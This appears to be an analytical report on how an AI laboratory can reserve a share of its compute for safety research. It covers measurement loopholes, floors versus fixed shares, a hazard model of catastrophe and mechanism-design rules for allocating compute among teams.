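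Anthropic's accounts illustrate how hard it would be for an outsider to check the narrower base. The company filed its registration statement, which US law requires before a public share sale, on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The filing treats compute as one shared pool, with a total and a cost for serving paying customers but no separate figure for safety research.

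Ten percent of the total would have been $895 million in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion, and 10 percent of that is $593 million. If Anthropic then decided that its staff's everyday use of Claude wasn't research, the amount would fall again, and nobody outside the company could say by how much.

Using the total also has a drawback. If the imaginary laboratory rents 20 more units to meet a surge in customer demand, its total rises to 120 and safety research must get 12. Customers then get only 18 of the 20 units unless capability research gets less. Leaders might avoid this by having a subsidiary rent the chips, so the rule should include any compute that another company holds or runs for the laboratory. The total is still the better base, because an outsider can compare it with published accounts.

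### Chips, hours or dollars

A percentage of chips is easy to count, but managers can exploit it by allocating the slower ones. Suppose a laboratory has 500 old chips and 500 new ones that are four times as fast. Its total capacity equals that of 2,500 old chips. If a rule gives safety research 10 percent of the chips and managers choose 100 old ones, safety research gets only 4 percent of the capacity. The New Yorker's account of the oldest cluster describes this kind of problem, though OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

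Counting GPU-hours isn't enough by itself, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. Adjusting for speed, as Epoch AI does with H100 equivalents, corrects most of the difference but doesn't account for whether a chip suits the work. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. A safety team whose software runs only on Nvidia chips would get little use from a share made up entirely of Trainium, however fast those chips are.

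A budget set in dollars fits the company's accounts, but the amount of compute it buys depends on the price. If the hourly price of a chip rises by 60 percent, a fixed budget buys 37.5 percent fewer hours. Managers can also set the price they charge the safety team. If the company rents chips for $2 an hour on long contracts but charges the team the short-term price of $3, the team gets a third less compute from the same budget.

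A drafter should measure compute in speed-adjusted hours and require that safety research receive the same mix of chips as capability research. If the accounts are in dollars, every team should pay the same internal price for the same chip.

### Reserved or used

OpenAI's word "secured" could mean only the chips running in July 2023, or it could include chips ordered for later. The difference is enormous at a laboratory with large contracts. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. An earlier Reuters figure, cited by IBTimes UK, was at least $518 billion over a decade, but it came from a confidential draft and used a different basis.

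Twenty percent of the larger sum is about $180 billion, while 20 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 is $1.8 billion. The two amounts aren't directly comparable because the first covers many years. Still, a company could announce a percentage of its contracts and then spend very little on safety for several years.

Suppose the laboratory reserves 10 units of compute for safety research in one quarter, but the team uses only 6. If the rule counts reserved compute, leaders can comply by reserving chips that the team can't use, perhaps because it is waiting for access to the newest model. If the rule counts used compute, the team has a reason to run pointless jobs to reach 10. Leaders also have a reason to approve experiments slowly and then cite the low usage as proof that safety research needs less.

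Idle chips are expensive, which adds pressure to reassign them. About 80 percent of the spending in the Reuters figure was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The laboratory can lend out idle hours, but it should still owe the full reserved amount. It should publish both reserved and used hours and record why they differ.

### Guaranteed or interruptible

Compute is interruptible when the laboratory can stop a job to make room for a more important one. A quarterly report can show that a project received many hours of compute even though interruptions made those hours hard to use. Suppose a safety experiment is interrupted after every 6 hours of running. Each time, it loses an average of 1 hour of unsaved work and spends another half hour of computing on recovery. The experiment therefore loses 1.5 of every 6 hours, so 10 units of compute do the work of 7.5.

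Poor timing can harm safety research more than losing hours of compute. A rule that sets only a quarterly total still allows customers to have priority at busy times. If they do, safety research will get most of its compute at night and in quiet weeks, and least around a major release, when researchers may urgently need to study the new model.

How much compute a team can use at once also matters. A steady 10 units for 13 weeks is 130 unit-weeks, but an experiment may need 40 units at once for three weeks, or 120 unit-weeks. A team that can't combine its hours has to go back to lobbying for extra compute each time. OpenAI's flex requests reportedly put its Superalignment team in this position.

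Guaranteeing every hour would be wasteful, because some work, such as running thousands of short tests, can be interrupted with little harm. The laboratory could guarantee 8 of the 10 units and make the other 2 interruptible, as long as it counts those 2 at their reduced value. If interruptions reduce their value by 25 percent, the 2 units count as 1.5, and the laboratory still owes half a unit.

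### Whether unused hours expire

A budget that expires gives its holder a reason to spend whatever is left. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the financial year as in an average week during the rest of it.

A year-end rush to spend doesn't prove waste on its own, since an agency may sensibly hold money back for emergencies and buy useful things if none occur. But Liebman and Mahoney also found that information technology projects started at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. The Justice Department, which could carry unused money over to later technology projects, didn't show the same fall in quality. One department is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with expiring budgets causing some of the waste.

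A safety team whose compute hours expire would face the same temptation. In the last week of the quarter, it might repeat old experiments with more samples than it needs, because returning unused hours would suggest that its share was too large. Letting it carry hours over removes much of this incentive.

Carrying over compute is more complicated than carrying over money, because nobody can store an hour of chip time. If the safety team leaves 4 of its 10 units idle this quarter, another team can use them now, but somebody must give up 4 units when the safety team wants them back. The carry-over is therefore a loan, and leaders may be tempted to cancel it once it becomes large, arguing that a team with 30 units carried over clearly has enough.

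The loan also shrinks relative to a growing fleet. Four units are 4 percent of a fleet of 100, but only 1.3 percent a year later if the fleet has tripled. The laboratory should therefore record the debt as a percentage of the fleet. It should also limit how much a team can save, perhaps to one quarter's share, to be used within the next two quarters. Without a limit, the safety team could hoard hours instead of doing research.

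If hours expire, they should go first to other safety researchers, inside or outside the company. Sending them straight back to capability research would reward whoever made them hard to use.

### Who receives the share

A rule that names a team makes the recipient clear, but leaders can end the obligation by dissolving the team. A rule that names a purpose, such as "safety", survives a reorganisation but lets leaders count work already under way. Suppose product teams at the imaginary laboratory use 6 units to make its chatbot safer, in addition to the 5 units used for safety research. If the laboratory then promises 10 units to "safety efforts across the company", the existing 11 units meet the promise. Even if the chatbot work deserves to count, the safety researchers who expected more compute would get no increase.

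Superalignment also depended heavily on Sutskever. Kahn's sources said that when he left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. A drafter can reduce this dependence by naming an office-holder to control the hours and a successor in case the post falls vacant. The office-holder could then assign hours to several teams, as OpenAI envisaged in its announcement, and the share would remain if one team closed.

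Together, these vague answers can reduce a promise to very little. If the imaginary laboratory promises safety research "10 percent of compute" and the base is research compute, safety research gets 5.5 units. If managers supply only old chips that run at 40 percent of the average speed, that falls to the equivalent of 2.2 units. Interruptions that waste a quarter of this reduce it to 1.65, and if a third of the remaining hours expire unused, safety research is left with 1.1 units, compared with the 5 it had before the rule.

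A tighter version of the rule might read: "Each quarter, safety research receives at least 10 percent of all speed-adjusted chip-hours available to the laboratory, including hours on chips that other companies run for it. Safety research receives the same mix of chips as capability research, and other jobs may not interrupt its work except in a declared emergency. It may carry over unused hours, up to one quarter's share, for two quarters. The head of safety research assigns the hours, or the board does if that post is vacant."

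This wording prevents most of the ways 10 units could shrink to 1.1, but it makes moving chips harder when customer demand jumps. Managers who want the compute back would also have more reason to stretch the meaning of "safety research".

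## Fixed shares, floors and shares that change at milestones

A rule that gives safety research "at least 10 percent" of compute sets a floor, so leaders may give more but not less. The laboratory could instead fix the share at exactly 10 percent, or set it to change when its models reach a stated level of capability. The choice depends on how far leaders' priorities differ from the rule writer's, and on how much leaders will learn after the rule takes effect.

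### Why leaders break promises they meant to keep

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is best today but will no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that many government policies have this problem. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) gives tax rates and monetary policy as examples. In a standard illustration, a government announces that it won't protect houses on a flood plain, so that nobody will build there. If people build anyway, protecting the houses becomes the better choice, and people who foresee this have little reason not to build.

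Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households. The government doesn't have to be greedy or torn between rival groups for it to arise.

Suppose the imaginary laboratory wants to hire a safety team and promises it 10 units of compute. The team is worth 6 to the laboratory whatever it works on. The compute is worth 8 if the team uses it for experiments and 10 if capability researchers use it. The laboratory gets 14 if it hires the team and keeps the promise, and 10 if the team never joins. But once the team has joined, the laboratory can get 16 by breaking the promise. If the team foresees this, it won't join, and the laboratory gets 10, even though its leaders would gladly have accepted 14.

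Jan Leike's remark that OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was an effective retention tool fits this pattern. When a promise of compute persuades researchers to stay, the organisation gets part of the benefit before it delivers the compute. That doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders meant to break the pledge, since leaders with good intentions would face the same temptation.

### Why a floor can beat a fixed share

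A fixed share that leaders couldn't change would solve the hiring problem, but it would also stop them from responding to anything they learned later. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this trade-off using a person who divides money between spending and saving. Beforehand, the person wants to maximise

θU(c) + W(k),

where *c* is spending now, *k* is saving, U and W measure how much the person values each, and θ measures how urgent current needs turn out to be. When the time comes, temptation shrinks the value of saving, and the person maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1.

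Only the person observes θ. If an outsider could verify it, a contract could set the right amount of saving for every level of need. Because no outsider can verify it, the earlier self can only decide which options to leave open.

Amador and colleagues find that the best set of options always includes a minimum level of saving. Without one, a person with the most urgent needs would spend more than their earlier self could want under any circumstances, so freedom at that extreme only does harm. At lower levels of spending, the person may be responding to a real need, so some freedom is useful. A minimum with complete freedom above it is the best rule only if the probabilities of the different levels of need meet a certain condition.

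Amador and colleagues also apply their reasoning to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, where the minimum becomes a spending cap. A laboratory's board and its leaders may be in a similar position if the board cares more about safety and the leaders know more about what the products need.

Suppose leaders divide all 100 units between product work, *p*, and safety research, *s*. The board wants to maximise *t* ln(*p*) + ln(*s*), while leaders maximise *t* ln(*p*) + 0.5 ln(*s*). Because of the logarithms, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The need for product work, *t*, is 1, 2 or 4 with equal chance, and only leaders learn its value.

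Someone who gives safety a weight of *w* will move compute until the last unit is worth the same in both uses, so that *t*/*p* = *w*/*s*. Safety then gets 100*w*/(*t* + *w*) units.

| Rule | Safety's units when *t* is 1, 2 and 4 | Board's value, summed over the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 33.3, 20 and 11.1 | 39.82 |
| Fixed share of 30 | 30, 30 and 30 | 39.94 |
| Floor of 25 | 33.3, 25 and 25 | 40.05 |
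| Board's ideal | 50, 33.3 and 20 | 40.25 |

The best fixed share is 30 percent, and the best floor is 25 percent. The floor closes about half the gap between discretion and the board's ideal, and the fixed share closes about a quarter. The differences look tiny because the values are logarithms. Moving from discretion to the floor is worth as much to the board as 2.3 percent more compute in every case, and moving from discretion to the fixed share is worth as much as 1.2 percent more compute.

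The floor does better because leaders exceed it when product need is low. The board can therefore set it at 25 instead of 30, which leaves more compute for products when they need it most.

The size of the disagreement matters a great deal.

| Leaders' weight on safety | Discretion | Fixed share of 30 | Best floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38.71 | 39.94 | 39.94, with a floor of 30 |
| 0.5 | 39.82 | 39.94 | 40.05, with a floor of 25 |
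| 0.9 | 40.24 | 39.94 | 40.25, with a floor of 20 |

If leaders care almost as much about safety as the board does, a fixed share is worse than having no rule. If they care much less, they never exceed the floor, so it works the same way as a fixed share. The best floor is never worse than the best fixed share here, because leaders exceed a floor only when the board would also want more for safety. A floor is therefore less risky for a board that is unsure of its leaders' priorities.

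The board can do better still by letting leaders give safety only 25 or 42 units, but this works only if it knows its leaders' preferences almost exactly. When product need is low, leaders would like to give safety 33.3 units. Since they can't, they choose 42, which they slightly prefer to 25, and the board's value rises to 40.14. However, if leaders gave safety a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.5, they would choose 25, and the board's value would fall to 39.88, which is worse than under the fixed share. A floor of 25 would still yield 40.04.

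Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of the original results by showing that the best rule can include deliberate waste, even for the most urgent needs. In a laboratory, this could mean letting leaders go below the floor only if they also switch off some chips. Leaders facing a real emergency might accept losing those chips when others wouldn't. The rule would be hard to defend while customers were waiting for compute.

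The example also treats each decision separately, but high demand for a product in one quarter usually continues into the next. Halac and Yared study the same trade-off for governments facing persistent shocks. In a long boom, a laboratory's leaders could be held to the floor for many quarters, and they would have more reason each time to ask the board to lower it.

### Proposed minimum shares

Published proposals ask for much more safety research than a laboratory seems to do, judging by the one available figure. According to Gan, Anthropic used rough labels to estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

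The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan also reports. In the imaginary laboratory, a third of research compute is about 18 units, compared with the 5 that safety gets now. But a budget also pays salaries, so a laboratory could meet the target by hiring safety staff without giving them many more chips. "Ethical use" could also cover work that safety researchers wouldn't consider safety research.

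*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the US government set two minimums for how companies use their compute. For example, companies might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. Auditors would then not have to separate safety from capability work. The imaginary laboratory would have to raise customers' share from 45 units to 70 and safety research from 5 to 25, which would cut capability research from 50 units to 5.

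If the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, that cut would reduce the pace to about 32 percent of its former level. But the group assumes that the safety work would also produce some capability progress, called spillover, equal to that from another 5 units of capability research. This would bring the pace back up to about 45 percent.

The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of around 5 percent rather than 25 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the publication rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress before raising the minimum.

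The AI Futures Project also objects to its own proposal because, under a constant share, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's model, halving capability research's share makes progress 29 percent slower at first but only 10 percent slower at the end, because the laboratory reaches the later stages with more chips than it would otherwise have had. The whole period lasts 4.1 months longer, and about 3.7 of those months come in the first half of the capability range.

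The group would therefore prefer a limit on the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors. This would respond to danger more directly than a share of compute. The group acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a share is easier to check. Replacing a fixed number with an assessment would bring back some of the lobbying that the number was supposed to prevent.

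In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a rule that takes effect only when a company crosses a threshold. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would encourage a company that crosses one to move compute and staff away from that research. The company could use them instead to serve customers, develop new applications, or do research that makes models safer or society more resilient.

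This requires little of a company if the danger never arrives. It may also be easier to agree on, because people who disagree about whether AI will cross a threshold can still agree on what should happen if it does. But Fist and colleagues don't say how much compute should move, and a company could use all of it to serve customers. If the imaginary laboratory moved 20 units out of capability research in this way, safety research might still have only 5.

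### Gan's scenario

Gan (2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out how these shares should change over time. The scenario begins when AI systems can automate coding and ends when they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. With the familiar split of 50, 5 and 45 units, this period lasts 18 months, while total compute doubles every six months. A regulator can change the split to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

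The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Gan writes it as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

*F* is capability, measured from 0 to 1. The term h(F) is the danger of each month spent with models at a given level, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability, however quickly the laboratory takes it. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion. Slower progress means more months at each level but the same number of steps.

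If safety research has *s* units out of 100, each month adds

0.086 × [½ + ½√(*s*/5)]

to the stock of knowledge. With 5 units, the brackets equal 1, and it takes about eight months of research to halve the hazard at any given capability and speed. With 14.8 units, it takes about six. Nearly three times the compute therefore speeds up learning by only about a third.

The danger levels are assumptions. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, and that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. The 0.086 in the formula comes from that last assumption, so it isn't a measurement of how productive safety research is.

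In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan values customer service by the square root of its compute, so the customers' share can fall from 45 units to 45 × (1 − 0.115)², or 35.2 units. The other 9.8 units go to safety research, bringing its total to 14.8.

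The regulator can also vary the split over time, as long as the total loss to customers stays the same.

| Rule, with capability research at 50 units throughout | Safety research's units | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8 | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8, then 5 | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | more than a third of the total, falling to 5 | 51.0% |

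These percentages describe one preprint's conditional scenario and are not estimates of the real chance of catastrophe. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the constant share reduces it to 16.3 percent and the twelve-stage rule to 13.8 percent. Gan reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and checking all of its output.

The comparison between the rules is more useful than the absolute figures for each. A constant share achieves about 72 percent of the reduction achieved by a rule with twelve stages, and changing the share once raises that to 95 percent. The other ten changes add very little, and each would create another opportunity for dispute.

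Providing the extra compute early reduces the danger more. Customers also lose less, because the laboratory still has fewer chips and weaker models. The two-stage rule switches to its second stage when capability has covered 30 percent of its range. Because progress is slow at first and then accelerates, reaching that point takes about 12 of the 18 months, so the extra safety research lasts for most of the period. Early delivery also leaves less compute for leaders to take back later.

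A company might still find the two-stage rule hard to accept, because customers would have 24.2 units instead of 45 for a year. Gan measures the value of services to customers, not revenue, so the model doesn't show whether a laboratory could afford to lose that much business.

The AI Futures Project's argument for saving time until late in the process also counts against this timing. In Gan's main case, a month of safety research adds as much knowledge at the start as at the end, and old knowledge works just as well on stronger models. If safety research becomes more productive as models improve, giving it a larger share later could be better. Gan calculates that safety's share should grow relative to customers' only if that productivity rises more than 3.2-fold over the period. Gan also assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast with the same compute, so it seems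 quite possible that they would help safety research by more than a factor of three.

### Who should give up the compute

In the table, all the extra safety compute comes from customers, but the regulator could take some of it from capability research instead. This would slow capability progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives but also means spending longer with models at each dangerous level. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger, and a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

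Each unit taken from capability research also delays the end of the 18-month period by about 0.11 months. How much harm that delay does depends on whether the research chips can serve customers afterwards. If they all can, customers will have 95 units once the research is finished, so every delay keeps them waiting for a large improvement, and taking the compute from customers does less harm. If the chips aren't suitable for serving customers, delay does much less harm, and it is better to take the compute from capability research. The two options do equal harm when the customer share after the research ends is 63.5 percent.

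Gan also finds that if capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, it should supply some of the extra safety compute whatever happens to the chips later, because a larger programme slows less when it loses a unit of compute. Gan applies this result to Anthropic because at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. But that figure also includes free users, safety research and internal use of Claude, so capability research alone may be below 64 percent.

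The answer also depends on how customers are assumed to value compute. With the square root, doubling their compute makes the service worth about 41 percent more. If doubling added only 19 percent (a fourth root), capability research should give up compute even when all its chips could later serve customers. If it added 68 percent (a power of three quarters), customers should supply all of the compute even when none of the chips could. Gan describes this assumption as a choice about how to value services, and the model can't be used to decide who should give up compute until someone makes that choice.

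A larger sacrifice also strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research, because customers value each remaining unit more as their share shrinks. Once customers have given up about 30 percent of their services, taking the next unit from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, even if all the research chips can serve customers later.

A safety floor on its own lets leaders choose which group loses compute, so they can take it from whichever group complains least. The AI Futures Project's separate minimum for customers would remove that choice, and all the compute would have to come from capability research.

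### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

The regulator may have to fix the shares before learning how productive safety research is. Gan tests how much this matters using 13 versions of the model. In one version, safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main case. In another, early knowledge loses half its protective effect by the time models reach the end of the capability range. Other versions include spillover, or danger that continues after the 18 months.

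The regulator has to choose one constant split that stays within the limits in all 13 versions, before knowing which version applies. For each version, Gan compares the chance of catastrophe under that split with the chance under the best constant split for that version. The difference is called regret, and the regulator picks the split with the smallest worst-case regret.

In the main case, the chosen split gives safety research 14.5 units. In the ten versions without spillover, regret is never more than 0.15 percentage points, and it stays below 0.3 points even when customers can give up much more. Committing to a split causes so little regret because the productivity of safety research doesn't affect what customers lose, so the regulator knows in advance how much safety compute the limits allow. In all ten versions, it is best to use nearly all of that compute.

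Gan models spillover by assuming that each unit of safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. With 14.5 units of safety research, progress is then about 2 percent faster than at full speed. Customers get better models sooner, which makes up for part of the service they gave up, so the regulator could have taken more compute for safety without exceeding the limit. But it had to choose a split that would also stay within the limit without spillover. Its regret is 5.4 points in the version that adds only spillover and 5.9 in the worst of the 13 versions.

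Most of that regret comes from missing the gains of a larger share when there is spillover, since the chance of catastrophe under the chosen split is nearly the same with spillover (58.7 percent) as without it (58.1 percent). In this version of the test, knowing in advance whether there was spillover would remove the entire worst-case regret of 5.9 points, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all. A laboratory that fixes a share early should therefore try to measure spillover and allow for a larger share if it finds some.

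A split can have low regret and still carry a high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the chosen split leaves a 96.8 percent chance of catastrophe, yet its regret is zero because no other constant split on Gan's list would do better. The test also covers only constant shares. Committing early to a two-stage rule could lead to more regret, because the best time to change the split may depend on how safety research works.

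Gan's result doesn't remove the board's problem in the earlier example. There, a fixed share worked badly because the need for product work varied and only leaders could observe it. Gan's 13 versions differ in how safety research works, but the need for product work stays the same in all of them, and the laboratory follows the regulator's instructions with no aims of its own. So even if a laboratory loses little by committing to a share before it understands safety research, it may still lose a lot by committing before it knows what its customers will need.

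That is a reason to set a floor that changes once. For example, the imaginary laboratory could guarantee safety research at least 20 units until its models pass a stated milestone, and at least 10 afterwards. The later floor would stay above today's 5 units in case safety research is most useful near the end. Leaders would gain by declaring the milestone early, or late if the floor were due to rise, so someone else should decide when the models have passed it. Before the milestone, leaders would still have to divide the other 80 units among everyone else who wanted them.

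## Dividing compute by units' own requests and bids

Even with a floor for safety research, the imaginary laboratory still has to divide most of its compute. The committee could ask each team to state its needs or submit a bid, then apply a formula to the answers instead of hearing arguments. Under some formulas, every team does best by answering honestly, but none of these formulas can determine how much safety research matters to the laboratory.

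### Why teams ask for too much

Suppose the laboratory has 30 units for three teams that need 6, 12 and 18. Their requests add up to 36, so it cuts each by a sixth and hands out 5, 10 and 15. If the first team asks for 12 instead, the requests add up to 42 and it gets 12/42 of the 30 units, or about 8.6, which is more than it can use. The other two lose about 1.4 and 2.1 units, so they will probably exaggerate next quarter. If all three request double what they need, they get 5, 10 and 15 again, but the committee now thinks it is 42 units short instead of 6, and may rent more chips than the teams need.

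A rule is strategy-proof if no unit can gain by misreporting its needs. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, express this as a condition on each unit's benefit *U*:

*U*(true report, others' reports) ≥ *U*(any other report, others' reports).

This must hold whatever a unit needs and whatever the other units report, so no unit has to guess what the others will do. Finding such rules is a problem in mechanism design, the study of rules for people who may misreport what they know. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) applies this approach to the United Kingdom's planned national network of research computers.

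Max-min fairness is strategy-proof for a single resource, meaning that no team can gain by misstating its needs. The laboratory offers each of the three teams an equal share, here 10 units. The first team takes only 6, and the other two split the remaining 4, so they get 12 each. The third team needs 18, but it would get 12 even if it asked for 30. The first team would gain nothing by asking for 12, because it would get 10 and could use only 6. Leaders can give some teams more weight, which entitles them to a larger share.

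This works only if teams have no use for compute beyond their stated need. Researchers can nearly always find something to do with spare GPU-hours, so all three teams might honestly ask for 30, and the rule would become a fixed split of 10 each. Teams can also gain by splitting up. If the third team splits into two groups that need 9 each, the first team still gets 6, while the second team and the two new groups get 8 each, so the third team's total rises from 12 to 16. Leaders can prevent this by dividing a team's weight when the team divides, but they still have to choose the weights.

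### Dominant resource fairness

Different jobs need processors and memory in different proportions. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, extended max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. The rule makes these shares as equal as possible.

The talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* uses a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 11 percent of the processors and 22 percent of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, which is 33 percent of the processors and 6 percent of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. The scheduler always starts the next task for the user with the smaller dominant share, which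 is the fraction of the cluster's supply of their dominant resource that they already hold.

| Task started | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors left | Gigabytes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 22% | 0% | 8 | 14 |
| B's first | 22% | 33% | 5 | 13 |
| A's second | 44% | 33% | 4 | 9 |
| B's second | 44% | 67% | 1 | 8 |
| A's third | 67% | 67% | 0 | 4 |

A runs three tasks and B runs two. If they had split the cluster in half, A could have run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, counting partial tasks.

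User A can't gain by overstating or understating its memory needs. If A claims to need 6 gigabytes per task, each task adds 33 percent to A's dominant share, which then matches B's after only 2.25 tasks. If A claims to need 2 gigabytes, the rule grants it enough processors for 4.5 tasks but only 9 gigabytes of memory, so A can still actually run only 2.25 tasks.

*Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) describes dominant resource fairness as the theoretical basis for fair sharing in Kueue, a system that queues jobs on shared clusters. Dominant resource fairness suits clusters whose users need different mixes of hardware. But it counts an hour of a trivial experiment the same as an hour of an urgent one, and users have equal claims unless someone assigns them weights.

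### What cluster users did to get machines

Ghodsi and colleagues report two cases of users manipulating a scheduler. A cloud provider had separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" tasks, the two stages of a common way of processing data. Some users found the map quota low, so they ran map work in slots meant for reduce tasks. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for a set share of the time, such as 80 percent. To reach that level, users added busy-loops, code that keeps a processor running without doing anything useful.

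These are anecdotes from a talk, without company names or any estimate of how common the behaviour was. Still, both companies had rewarded something that users could easily change, and the second had meant to prevent waste.

A scheduler designed to keep all its hardware busy has a similar weakness. In another example from the talk, a cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users run tasks that each need 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Memory runs out first, so half the processors sit idle. If one user falsely claims to need 2 processors per task, that user's tasks appear to make better use of the cluster, and the scheduler gives that user about 95 percent of it.

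### Rules that remember past use

A safety team may need little compute for two months and a lot when a new model is ready for testing. Such a team does badly under max-min fairness, which ignores what each team received in earlier rounds. Zahedi and Freeman give an example with three teams that each contribute 1 unit a month to a shared pool. Two of them want 2 units every month. The third wants nothing for two months and then 6 units. Each team wants 6 units over the three months, but the first two get 4 each and the third gets 1.

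Karma, a scheduler that Vuppalapati and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a record of past use. As Zahedi and Freeman describe it, Karma guarantees each team a fraction of its own contribution and gives the remaining compute first to the teams that have received least so far. Teams earn credits when others borrow their compute and spend credits when they borrow. In the example, with no guarantee, the third team gets all 3 units in the last month, and each team's total is 3. With a guarantee of one half, the totals are 3.5, 3.5 and 2. With a full guarantee they are 4, 4 and 1 again, because the other teams keep their own units when the third team wants back the compute it lent.

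This memory gives teams a reason to misreport. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two teams share 2 units a month for two months. Each unit is worth 0.4 to the first team in the first month and 1 in the second, while the second team needs compute only in the second month. If the first team reports honestly, it gets both units in the first month, worth 0.8 in total, then loses priority and gets nothing in the second. If it claims to need nothing in the first month, the teams split the second month's units and it gets one, worth 1. The first team therefore does better by hiding its first-month need, which leaves that month's 2 units unused.

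Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that ignores teams' identities can be strategy-proof, leave no resources idle while a team needs them, and reliably give lenders priority in recovering what they lent. Their rule, LendRecoup, keeps the last two properties. A team that lies under this rule can't gain in the current round but may gain in later ones.

### Bids and second-price charges

A request for 10 units of compute doesn't show whether they are vital or convenient. If the laboratory gives teams tokens, an internal currency, they can show this by bidding. In the simplest version, each team gets compute in proportion to its bid. If two capability teams bid 48 and 36 tokens for 30 units and a safety team bids 6, the price that uses up all 30 units is 90/30, or 3 tokens per unit, so the teams get 16, 12 and 2 units.

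A second-price auction is better at encouraging honest bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one team values a block of chips at 8 tokens and another values it at 6. If both bid honestly, the first team wins and pays 6. If the first team bid 7, it would still pay 6, and if it bid 5, it would lose the block. If the second team bid 9, it would win but pay 8 for a block it values at 6.

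The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends this to many items by charging each winner for what the other bidders lose because it took part. The charge leaves out losses to people who don't bid, which matters for safety research because much of its benefit goes to people outside the laboratory.

### The Groves scheme for divisions

A company can also change how it rewards managers. Groves (*Incentives in Teams*, 1973) looked for pay rules that lead the managers of semi-autonomous units to report accurately. Groves and Loeb (*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, 1979) studied the same problem for a headquarters that funds and coordinates divisions. In the usual form of the Groves scheme, a manager's score is their own division's actual result plus the results the other divisions forecast for themselves.

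Suppose headquarters has one block of 10 units. Division A would earn 12 from it and Division B would earn 9. If both report honestly, A gets the block. A's manager scores 12 for A's result, and B's manager scores 12 for A's forecast. If B's manager claims 15, B gets the block and earns only 9, so that manager's score falls from 12 to 9.

Paying both managers for the same 12 would be expensive, so headquarters can subtract from each manager's 12 what the other division would have earned alone. A's manager then scores 12 − 9 = 3, and B's scores 12 − 12 = 0. Neither manager can change their own deduction by lying about their division. A's manager gets the same 3 that a bidder would gain in a second-price auction by valuing the block at 12 and paying 9.

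The scheme assumes that managers care about these scores. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (Harris, Kriebel and Raviv, 1982) criticises much of the earlier literature because its managers have no stake in who gets the resource, so headquarters could simply ask them what they know. In the paper's model, each division chooses an internal price from a published schedule, and its manager's pay falls by the cost of what the division receives. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* notes that the standard result on truth-telling also assumes managers don't mind effort.

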